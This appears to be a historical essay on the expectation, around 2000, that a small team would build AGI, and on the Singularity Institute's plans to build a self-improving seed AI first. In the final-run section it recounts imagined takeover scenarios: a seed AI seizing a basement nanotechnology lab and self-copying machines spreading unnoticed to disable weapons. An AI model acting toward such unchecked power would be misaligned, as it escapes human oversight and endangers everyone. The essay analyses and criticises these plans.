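# The expectation that a small team would build AGI, and safety groups' plans to build it themselves

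## What the small-team scenario claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can do, unlike a narrow program that only plays chess or reads handwriting. Around 2000, a small circle of people who took AGI seriously, and soon came to fear it, expected a few programmers to find the right idea and turn it into a program on hardware they could afford. The program would then improve itself far past human ability before the rest of the world noticed much.

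That picture is the small-team scenario. Its leading advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. The nonprofit renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky and the institute concluded from this scenario that a group that cared about safety should build AGI itself before less careful developers did (the build-it-first plan).

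### The self-improvement loop

The scenario starts with a seed AI. In *Re: AI*, a mailing list post, Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to make new hardware through nanotechnology. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The seed AI can start well below human ability if it is good enough at AI programming to begin the loop.

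The statistician I. J. Good had made the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and the result would be what Good named an "intelligence explosion". Good thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. (The idea is older still. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lists a 1959 version by Good and a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.)

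Good's argument doesn't settle whether an AI that redesigns itself would keep improving or level off. If each redesign produces half the gain of the one before, the total gain levels off at twice the first. If each produces at least as much gain as the last, ability keeps growing until it hits some physical limit. In a later analysis of self-improving AI, J. S. Hall made the related point that people might be able to build a mind equal to their own, and that mind might be able to build another equal, without either being capable of unlimited improvement.

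The argument also leaves open how long an explosion takes and where it happens. A hard takeoff (or "foom") is a rise from below human ability to far above it in hours, days or weeks. A local takeoff is a single project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world combined. Either can happen without the other. Thousands of firms trading improvements might produce a very fast takeoff with no single firm far ahead, and one laboratory might pull ahead of everyone over ten years.

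Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already described much of the scenario's speed and surprise in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, followed by a runaway quicker than any earlier technical revolution. The trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, one of whom Vinge imagined protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". But he expected writing the software to involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and better interfaces was probably an easier route than AI.

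### Six claims that can fail separately

Put together, the scenario makes six claims:

1. Insight is the bottleneck. The world lacks AGI because nobody understands intelligence well enough, and more computers or more engineers would not fix that.
2. A few people suffice. A handful of very able programmers can find the insight and turn it into a working program.
3. Modest hardware suffices. The program will run on machines that a small organisation can afford.
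4. The rise is fast. Once the program can improve itself, a hard takeoff follows.
5. One project pulls ahead of the world. The takeoff is local, and competitors cannot catch up or buy their way in.
6. Outsiders get little warning. Governments, rival laboratories and the public see nothing that would tell them in time.

Someone could accept the fourth claim but reject the second, for instance by expecting a ten-thousand-person company to set off an intelligence explosion in a week. Yudkowsky held all six claims in some form, though with qualifications that are easy to omit in a summary.

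*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the institute's near-book-length design document, qualifies the first three claims. Yudkowsky drew a line for the intelligence a person would need in order to build AI, which was far above human level in 2001 but sank slowly as computers improved. Below it was a row of peaks, one for the ability of each current project, and AI would arrive when the line touched the highest peak. Forecasters usually drew a rising curve of computing power instead and marked where it crossed the power of a human brain. On Yudkowsky's view, hardware matters because it can substitute for genius. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, an ordinary desktop chip of the day, would be "vastly smarter than I am". The claim about modest hardware therefore depended on a clever enough team, a condition that became easier to meet every year.

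Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and acquires, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky argued that designers of AI goals should plan for the most abrupt rise, just as bridge designers plan for far more and far heavier trucks than will probably come. Yudkowsky also thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. The argument from caution would hold even if a hard takeoff were quite improbable, but it is a much weaker reason to race to be first than to design goals that could withstand such a takeoff.

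Vinge expected plenty of general signs beforehand, such as machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs, but he expected the event itself to come without warning.

### From the claims to the plan

None of the six claims is a recommendation to build AGI. The build-it-first plan needs three more premises: someone will build AGI anyway, the first builder decides the outcome, and the careful group can build it first. The institute's goal was Friendly AI, its term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as the AI rewrites itself.

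In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up its most dangerous technologies. In reply, Yudkowsky defended the premise that someone will build AI anyway. Saying "we" should give it up, he argued, assumes a unity that humanity does not have. If the United States and most other countries banned the work, computers would still get cheaper, and AI would come within reach of a non-complying state, then of a faction, then of a lone hacker in a basement. Vinge had made a similar argument from competition: the economic and military advantages are so large that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The case against a ban depends heavily on the claim that AI needs only modest hardware. A ban would be nearly unenforceable if building AI took only a desktop computer and a good idea, but easier to enforce if it took a power station.

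If takeoff is both hard and local, it follows fairly directly that the first builder decides the outcome. One AI would gain overwhelming power within days, and the goals it started with would determine what happened next. Yudkowsky hoped for what he called a Transition Guide, a Friendly superintelligence that would develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through whatever followed. If takeoff were slower or more widely shared, later builders and governments would also influence the outcome, and being first would matter much less.

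The last premise, that the careful group can win, needed the most argument. Yudkowsky thought that making an AI Friendly would take deep understanding, but less than a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI. A careless rival would save little time by skipping this work, so differences in talent and money between projects would matter more. He also expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well.

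This held only while computing power was scarce. If it became abundant, crude methods such as evolving programs by trial and error would work as well as careful design, and a project that skimped on safety would have the advantage. Humanity might then get through with ten leading projects, Yudkowsky wrote, "but not a hundred". Cheaper computers reduce the genius needed to build AI but not the genius needed to make it Friendly, so every year of delay favours the careless. The document concludes that Friendly AI should come shortly after AI first becomes computationally feasible, and gives this as a reason for the institute to run its own project.

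The argument is coherent, but the claims that give a small charity a chance (that AGI depends on insight and needs few people and modest hardware) give the same chance to every other small group. Yudkowsky expected a correlation between talent and caution to favor the cautious groups, but he supported this with reasoning and no data. The team would also have to solve an extremely hard problem in computer science before anyone else and get it right the first time. A hard takeoff allows no trial run, and Yudkowsky's own list of conservative assumptions requires zero unrecoverable errors in the first version to pass human level.

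### The rival forecast: hardware sets the date

Other people who expected human-level AI at the time disagreed with this scenario because they thought the bottleneck, and so the date, depended on compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers now often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In the 1990s the usual unit was MIPS, millions of instructions per second.

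In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match a human mind. He started with the retina, which by his estimate performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess. If price trends continued, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

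In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil generalised the trend by plotting 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. He found that the computing speed a dollar could buy had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. A later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, put the brain at 10^16 calculations a second and forecast that $1,000 would buy that speed around 2023. This figure for the brain is a hundred times Moravec's, yet the forecast dates are close. When computing power doubles yearly, a hundredfold error shifts the forecast date by less than seven years, which is a large part of why these forecasts seemed so robust.

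If they were right, most of the scenario was doubtful. Anyone could see AGI coming by tracking the price of computing, and no project would have an obvious way to get far ahead of the rest of the world, because everyone could buy the same chips. Kurzweil also expected explosive change, but he saw it as the steep part of a smooth curve, with a whole civilisation merging with its machines.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected to Moravec's forecast in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He asked whether, if computing power drives progress, one should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation and the price of computing halves every year. Full AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times more than each workstation has, so it becomes possible after 20 halvings, in year 20. If all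 but ten researchers are fired and each of the ten gets a $10 million machine, the hardware is good enough by year 14.

Moravec still bet against the ten. He thought they could not do enough trial and error in the time, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model left out the factors that mattered, namely how many trials AI would take and how the rate of successful trials varied with people and machines. Nobody knew either of these. Ten people might well build AGI if it required one deep theory, but they had no chance if it required a hundred thousand small discoveries.

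### Why the scenario looked reasonable in 2000

Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the orthodoxy in the 1970s was that insight was the bottleneck. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI as a field, wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. He jokingly estimated that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", a team of only five people.

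Working conditions in AI research fitted the small-team scenario. According to Moravec, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank and more groups shared them, so researchers used the progress in hardware to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and by the mid-1980s each had a $10,000 workstation. A serious supercomputer would have cost more than the few million dollars the field had spent on computers over decades. A typical AI project was a handful of programmers with ordinary machines, and in 1996 a program running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

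Seed AI had a rough precedent. Yudkowsky pointed to Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted of rules of thumb, some of which rewrote other rules, including the rules that did the rewriting. Many of the rewritten rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running. It had no general intelligence and never began runaway self-improvement, so it is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, but it showed that one researcher could get a self-modifying program to run.

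Bigger machines had often failed to help. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He told Hanson that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of it, when his desktop computer did 20. Chess was the great exception. Chess programs had improved for forty years as they searched more positions, and speech and character recognition had begun to improve with faster machines too. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they looked limited by computing power, and had chosen others that seemed limited by knowledge. Progress in chess therefore did not prove that the rest of intelligence would follow. The scaling laws that later let laboratories calculate how much a larger training run would improve a model did not exist, and in 2000 a group with a few million dollars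 had no method that made spending it all on computers clearly the best choice.

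## 1998 to 2001: from an open-source AI industry to a private team

Yudkowsky's first plan for building AGI relied on an industry rather than a small team. He meant to start an open-source software project, grow it into an industry, and make the seed AI from what the industry produced. Eight months after publishing the plan, he declared large parts of it obsolete, and a private research team replaced the industry in his plans.

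In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, a mailing list post, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished technical document on how to build a seed AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) then worked backwards from that design to the tools its builders would need, until he reached something an ordinary good programmer could start on. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He announced the plan on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010, assuming that work began soon.

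Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected armies to turn it into weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a smarter-than-human mind to exist before then. His best guess was that, without intervention, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, so the project had to bring AI forward by at least ten years, and preferably to 2005.

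### From a programming language to a seed AI

The easiest piece was Flare, a new programming language. Flare would store programs, their data and the state of a running program in XML, a text format in which tags label each item. Because anyone can add tags to XML, a programmer or another program could attach notes to any part of a Flare program, such as an explanation of what a function was for. An AI could use those notes to reason about the code. Flare was also much easier to explain than AI, and Yudkowsky thought he could hand it to another competent programmer after about a month of writing it up. An early success would bring the project contacts and credibility. But in January 2000, Flare had half a megabyte of design notes and no finished design, and he confessed to "aggravated vaporware" for describing it at all.

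Next came Aicore, a general framework for AI programs. Its building blocks were domain modules, which Yudkowsky called "domdules", each covering one subject. A module had to do four things:

- represent the subject in data structures
- notice simple facts about it, such as similarities or small causal links
- understand those facts by connecting them to goals and larger designs
- invent a design that meets a given goal

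A programmer who wanted an AI for cash-flow analysis would write only the cash-flow module. Aicore would supply the planning, prediction and causal reasoning. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies in another subject could, with a little experience, look for them in cash flow.

In the first version, Aicore One, people would write most of this by hand. It would be unable to learn new subjects on its own or redesign its architecture. Yudkowsky described it as "simply an idea" that needed at least a month of thought before it became a design.

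Yudkowsky's benchmark for Aicore One, the first stage of his plan, was Eurisko, Lenat's program of rules that rewrote other rules. He called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI. It combined general rules of thumb with models of particular subjects, and by his account it had produced things no human had, in areas from game-playing to chip design. Even so, it roughly matched only the first stage. Aicore One was to have at least as much ability to examine and improve itself as Eurisko, and he did not expect Aicore One to be an intelligent entity, let alone to take off.

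Eurisko's source code was not available, so nobody could easily check how much further it might have gone, and Yudkowsky worked from Lenat's papers. He still found the record "oddly comforting" because he thought Eurisko was the only attempt anyone had made at a whole artificial mind, and it had done pretty well, so there was no long history of failure to explain. This was thin evidence, since it came from one program known mainly through its author's reports.

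Yudkowsky planned for the industry to grow out of a dull use of AI, making software cheaper to write, debug and maintain. He wanted to avoid promising to replace human experts, a promise on which AI companies had repeatedly failed. People have a visual cortex but nothing comparable for code, so he compared a programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel, and he thought an AI with a built-in sense for code could help a great deal. By his figure, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a moderate saving would give companies a strong reason to adopt Aicore and improve it. It would also give them a reason to work on AI's ability to program, the skill a seed AI needs most.

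(Anyone who has watched coding assistants become a main commercial use of AI will find this the most prescient part of the document. The method was wrong, since it relied on people writing modules by hand, but the market was there.)

Programs built on Aicore would use a shared online store to trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky worried that all the interesting gains might come in the first two days, after which nobody would have a reason to take part. He hoped the industry would pay for better hardware. If software kept improving on faster machines, as Deep Blue had, ordinary customers would keep buying new computers, and their money would fund the chip factories that supercomputers depended on.

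The turning point was the self-optimising compiler. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions a processor can run. Once enough modules understood Flare and other languages, an AI could translate any program into Flare, work out what it did, and rewrite it as fast machine code. It could do the same with its own code, so it would be able to read every part of itself.

Even this did not make a seed AI. Yudkowsky expected such a system to produce a highly optimised version of the existing design, perhaps with some new tricks, but not a new kind of design. It might manage "all kinds of coding tricks" and still be unable to do scientific research. This is an example of the levelling-off problem from Good's argument, in which a program can make itself much faster without getting better at finding the next improvement.

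The last stage, a seed AI named Elisson, had to supply what was missing. Its builders would take the best version of Aicore and explain everything to it in terms it could manipulate, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the architecture. They would also give it the goal of "better thinking", defined as representing, predicting and manipulating reality more successfully. Yudkowsky argued that a search through all possible designs could in theory find any innovation, so a self-modifying mind that understood search should be able to innovate in practice. This is the weakest step in the document, because nearly all the difficulty lies in searching a vast space of designs in limited time, and he mostly left that to the "spark of creativity" that the builders would somehow add.

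### Too complex for one project

Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project to build with the money it could realistically raise. A group working alone would use all its resources on a few simple algorithms and crude versions of its own tools. Every brilliant idea would take up programming time in a closed project, but a brilliant enough idea could bring more programmers to an open one. He turned down venture capital for the same reason. Investors would insist on owning the design, leaving the project with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers.

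He also believed that because the founders of AI had planned small projects on feeble computers, they adopted theories of the mind that promised success with those resources.

The plan therefore partly contradicts the second claim of the small-team scenario, that a handful of programmers can find the insight and build the program. The nonprofit at the centre, a "Singularity Institute", would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff once it found a major sponsor. Yudkowsky thought an institute of that size could probably finish the program given unlimited time, but he wanted the industry partly because time was short.

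About $100,000 would start the work, with one developer on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore, and $300,000 would fund it for three years. Around $10 million would pay for full development teams. With $100 million to $1 billion, the institute "should definitely be able to make it". Yudkowsky hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year and a business-ready Aicore in three or four. He did not expect many users for the first four years, which left six years for everything else. He called all the development times wild guesses.

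The final step was much more concentrated than the rest. Elisson might need a centralised effort and would need an "immense amount of ultra-top-flight brainpower". Somebody would also have to decide what goals to give it. Yudkowsky's first answer was "Well, me, of course", and his more considered one was whoever understood the AI best. He regarded this as an engineering question, and he did not want a government, a public vote or even the institute's own board to settle it. (He was also prepared to move the project abroad if legislation got in its way.)

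He feared a board of wealthy funders who had thought the Singularity sounded exciting but would lose their nerve when the program was ready, or would insist on adding something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. To protect against this, the institute would publish its code, its accounts and even its salaries, so that the engineers could leave and set up a rival institute if the board interfered. He wrote that secrecy usually helps only the people holding the secret, a view that contrasts with the institute's later habits.

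### The final run

Yudkowsky had at first wanted to run the seed AI on other people's computers. In *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined a custom of donating the world's idle computing power to a charity on the eighth of every month. In this scenario, the institute applies for the January 2008 slot and announces only that it is testing an AI. At 9 a.m. the program begins to rewrite itself wholesale. By 10 it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity has happened across the planet.

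By January 2000, Yudkowsky had given up on using donated computers because they would have made the project a tempting target for regulation and protest, and a run on them could go wrong in too many ways. In the published plan, he considered three possibilities for the hardware. The institute might already have it in the basement. It might quietly rent the hardware for a few days, for a couple of million dollars. Or no existing machine might be powerful enough, in which case the researchers would try the best one available, fail, and keep working until a significantly better supercomputer appeared.

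This is a looser version of the claim that modest hardware suffices, because an organisation with a rich donor could afford a couple of million dollars but a hacker in a basement could not. Yudkowsky's fallback, in case nanotechnology came first, was to design a "brute force" seed AI in advance and run it on the enormously faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible, using the extra hardware to make up for missing intelligence.

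He thought the AI was very unlikely to stop near human level. He argued that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so a modest rise in general intelligence around the human level must bring a sharp rise in programming ability. He concluded that a self-modifying AI would be improving fastest just as it passed us. The comparison is half a joke, and it doesn't include an estimate of how long the AI would take to pass through the human level.

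Yudkowsky said the institute should have a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine ready in its basement. He expected a superintelligence to use these to develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, with a range from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks. Tiny self-copying machines would then spread unnoticed, probably for a few hours, until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. When a reader remarked that taking control might upset those in power, Yudkowsky replied that he knew and was writing a section about it.

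Everything after the software takeoff depended on that laboratory. Yudkowsky admitted that he was no expert in nanotechnology and "could be totally off base". If cheap equipment and a very good mind are not enough to produce molecular machines within weeks, a hard takeoff would give the institute only an extraordinarily capable program on a rented computer, and other people would have time to respond.

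### The institute and the change of plan

Yudkowsky did not want to found the organisation himself. He thought the job needed someone with charisma and a talent for administration, and he preferred to work on Aicore. According to Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page, Yudkowsky incorporated it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). It was a nonprofit under Georgia law, funded entirely by individual donors. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

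That September a mailing-list member asked whether the new institute meant to study the coming Singularity or to promote a belief system. "Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins added that another group's website was handling conferences and general studies of the subject. When the institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity.

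MIRI (2025) later described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. That description fits *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, but it fits the plan of January 2000 poorly, because that plan was meant to make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky did want later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system, in case one of them took off unexpectedly. But he saw AI mainly as a way to save humanity from a different danger, and he wrote that humanity could not afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

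The industry was the first part of the plan to be dropped. After the founding, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the document saying that starting an AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary and that the institute did not currently intend to use open source. A private research team would design the seed AI, and three stages would replace the whole sequence of technologies. Rice's timeline dates the change to 1 September 2000, five weeks after the incorporation.

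His reason was that he now understood seed AI better, so building one might take fewer resources than he had thought. He referred readers to the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* for the details. When he released its first sections that May, Yudkowsky (2000) told the mailing list in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

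The change of plan from an industry to one team was based on a theory. The note mentions no working program or successful experiment. In January Yudkowsky had criticised the founders of AI for adopting theories of the mind that suited the resources they happened to have. By September he had a very small institute and a new theory under which a small institute might be enough. He may have had good reasons for the theory, but his own criticism applies to it, and he could answer that criticism only by building something.

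Flare lasted a couple of years longer than the rest of the January plan. The institute began developing it in July 2001 under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin. In *Milestones for GISAI*, published the following month, Yudkowsky (2001) still called the language necessary, but he now saw it as a more powerful tool that would not determine the shape of the AI. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

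## 2001 to 2009: designing the seed AI and looking for people to build it

Yudkowsky still had to turn his new theory of general intelligence into a design that programmers could follow. He set one out in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), and then in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a long paper for a book that the AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. In the second paper, he blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind all of intelligence. He thought intelligence needed many specialised parts that depend on each other, like the organs of a body.

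Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program high-level thinking directly and leave out the layers beneath it. A typical program stored "hamburger" as a bare label that got its meaning only from links to other labels. If someone replaced every label with a random code, nobody could work out which one had meant hamburger and which had meant chair. He compared this to researchers who don't know how addition works and try to type in every sum of two 32-bit numbers, which would take 18 billion billion entries. In his analogy, some of them blame their failure on a lack of computing power.

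His design had five levels, each built on the one below:

1. Code: the programs and data structures that people write, which correspond to neurons in a brain.
2. Sensory modalities: built-in systems that pick out features of an input, as human vision picks out edges and motion.
3. Concepts: patterns that the AI learns from experience, stores and reuses.
4. Thoughts: one-off combinations of concepts, like sentences, that build or change a mental image.
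5. Deliberation: sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design something.

Yudkowsky illustrated the middle levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He pictured a pyramid with smooth edges. His mind had made the triangle solid because bulbs are solid, and had smoothed the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. This took less than a second. He thought it was possible only because the concepts acted on a visual image, and that a program with no senses would have nothing for its concepts to act on.

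Yudkowsky wrote that the most important skill for an AI developer was "knowing what not to program". The programmers would write the AI's code and senses, but the AI would learn its concepts in simple virtual worlds, because concepts typed in by hand would be brittle and the AI might be unable to change them.

The design also had to run on computers that a small organisation could get. Yudkowsky thought a human brain had millions or hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a 2002 personal computer. But a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in under a second takes fewer than 200 consecutive steps, while a computer chip could do about 2 billion in a second. If the brain recalls something by comparing the present scene with every stored memory at once, a computer might instead use a long calculation that files similar memories together. Yudkowsky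 called such a redesign "much scarier" than copying the brain's method, because it came with even less of a guarantee. The claim that modest hardware would be enough therefore depended on algorithms that nobody had invented yet.

### A sense for source code

The plan of January 2000 had already proposed giving an AI a built-in sense for code. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a mailing list post, explained what having such a sense would mean. A person reading a tic-tac-toe program works out what each line should do and builds up an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of the lines themselves and starts reasoning from what the lines were supposed to do.

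An AI with a sense for code would take in as much of a program at once as its working memory allowed. It would notice that a line never checks for missing data as directly as an eye notices an edge. One way to produce such perceptions would be to run each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to see what it does. Yudkowsky stressed that this sense would only perceive: "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." The AI would write code later, after it had formed concepts about what it saw.

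The 2002 paper proposed a more concrete test. The two standard programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, are a procedure that calls itself and one that runs a loop. The AI should perceive both as the same piece of code. Yudkowsky thought an AI with this ability might beat people at programming long before it matched them at everything else, so self-improvement could begin below human level.

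### One round of self-improvement

A young seed AI would understand very little of itself, so its programmers would start it on small parts with clear measures of success. Take the part that retrieves a concept when the AI needs one. On Yudkowsky's account, improving it would go roughly like this:

1. The programmers explain what the part is for and supply two measures, how fast it finds a concept and how useful that concept is.
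2. The AI examines the part through its sense for code and recognises the algorithm.
3. It works out how the algorithm affects the two measures and designs an alternative.
4. It tests the alternative and keeps it if the measures improve.
5. The better part makes the whole AI slightly more capable, and it may now see an improvement that it missed before.

The last step decides whether there is an intelligence explosion. If the AI has rebuilt only a few small parts of itself, improving one of them is unlikely to reveal much else to improve, and progress stops until the programmers step in. Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes, where the result depends more on their spacing than on how hard the first one falls. He did not estimate the spacing, and he admitted that nobody knew at what stage an AI could keep improving without human help.

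Yudkowsky argued that the past was a poor guide to how a seed AI would grow. Human knowledge grows faster and faster because each discovery helps people make more, but their brains stay the same. A seed AI would also improve its own mind. He didn't conclude that its growth would be exponential from the start, because that mind would begin very weak.

He expected people to do most of the work for a long time. At first the AI would only tidy code as a compiler does. Then it would improve a handful of parts without noticeably speeding up the project. Later it would take over a significant share of the work, while nearly all the creative progress still came from the programmers. In the fourth stage, AI and programmers would make the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers would be better at it or have more time. He ended the list there because AI researchers treated anything beyond it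 as taboo. (He then argued anyway that it would be too much of a coincidence if every limit on an AI's progress fell exactly at human level.)

Recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because the team would have to build a working general intelligence largely by hand before self-improvement was of much use. This makes the small-team scenario considerably less plausible than the term "seed AI" suggests.

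### Milestones, a language and a date

In August 2001, Yudkowsky listed the project's first milestones. The parts of the AI would first have to work in isolation, then work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance, plan what each part would contribute, and debug the system until it produced that thought, but they could not write special code for it.

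After that, the work would split into three tracks, for concepts, thoughts and deliberation. On the first track, the programmers would write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they would delete it, put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was obviously useful, and see whether the AI formed it on its own. They would then move on to "three" and eventually "number", which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe partway through this work.

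Once the AI had general intelligence, it would use that intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. The remaining work would be more like teaching than programming. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff would probably begin before the AI was equal to a human, and the programmers had to finish making it Friendly by then. But he couldn't rule out an earlier takeoff. He believed the many things he knew how to do should be enough to cause a takeoff, but he didn't know which of them were necessary.

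Nearly three years later, the institute had reached none of the milestones. In the first issue of the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) described the AI as an "upcoming software development project" that the institute was not yet ready to start. By 2009 Yudkowsky had discarded the 2002 design, which he said was "out the window, of course".

Flare, the programming language, got a little further. In April 2001 Yudkowsky said work on it couldn't begin until someone could run it full-time, and Brian Atkins said the institute had no plans to rely on it. The project launched that July, and its home page listed a team of five, including Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped to write the first line of Flare code in late August. It thought work on the AI would probably begin before Flare was ready, in which case the team would write a prototype in Python. Programmers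 who later read the cancelled project's documentation found a long list of proposed features, few programs written in Flare, and no finished language.

The institute's best-known forecast also seems to date from 2001. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in an online archive of AI predictions, quotes him as guessing that the final stage of "our" seed AI would go critical between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Nobody had begun to write the program at the time. The archive attributes the quotation to *Creating Friendly AI* but took it from a much later forum post, so the exact wording is uncertain. The dates are plausible, since the plan of January 2000 had aimed for 2010.

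### Why the coding stopped

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was certainly not worried about seed AI becoming "a nemesis of humanity". In an autobiographical blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained that he had believed that if humanity survived long enough to create a smarter mind, that mind would be too smart to be corrupted. On this view, the main danger was that something else would kill everyone first, so it was safer to build the smarter mind sooner.

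He began working on Friendly AI before he gave up this belief, and for a while he kept his old schedule and added the new problem to it. His 2001 milestones include building Friendliness into the AI during development. The 2002 paper ends with a statement that he intends to try to build a mind as soon as the institute finds funding.

Yudkowsky's view changed in late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals from 1997 and concluded that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He had argued carefully for going ahead without complete knowledge, and he now saw that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't reduce the risk. He compared his plans to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, when the only safe policy would have been to refuse to move until he knew the ground was safe.

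This undercut an important part of the case for racing. Yudkowsky used to reply to calls for delay by saying that careless projects would win if careful ones slowed down. He now thought this comparison between projects was irrelevant. "I was not being graded on a curve," he wrote, meaning that even the most careful project in the world could build an AI that killed everyone.

Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, but the institute's behaviour fits it. Emerson reported that by May 2004 the institute had a policy of not starting any project that might threaten humanity's existence until it had proof that the result would be good for everyone. It considered the seed AI's architecture nearly complete, while the theory of Friendliness needed much more work. Under the 2001 plan, a team could begin coding and finish the safety work along the way, but now the theory had to come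 first.

The institute still meant to build the AI after Yudkowsky changed his mind. His new view made the builder's competence matter more, but it didn't suggest that other people would stop trying to build AI or that the first AI to take off would matter any less. The alternatives also looked too expensive. In December 2002 Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations try to enhance human intelligence, but he thought it would take at least $100 million a year to get started. The institute argued in its bulletin that AI needed fewer resources and was easier for a small organisation to advance.

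Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented on the 2008 post that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that started with the theory was unlikely to win the race to build AGI. Another reader replied that building it sooner was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome.

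Both objections are sound, and together they weaken the build-it-first plan, because each month the careful group spends on Friendliness makes it less likely to be first. As a solution, a third commenter suggested that if Yudkowsky finished the theory as someone else finished the AGI, people might be able to combine the two. But in that case a safety group would not need to build anything.

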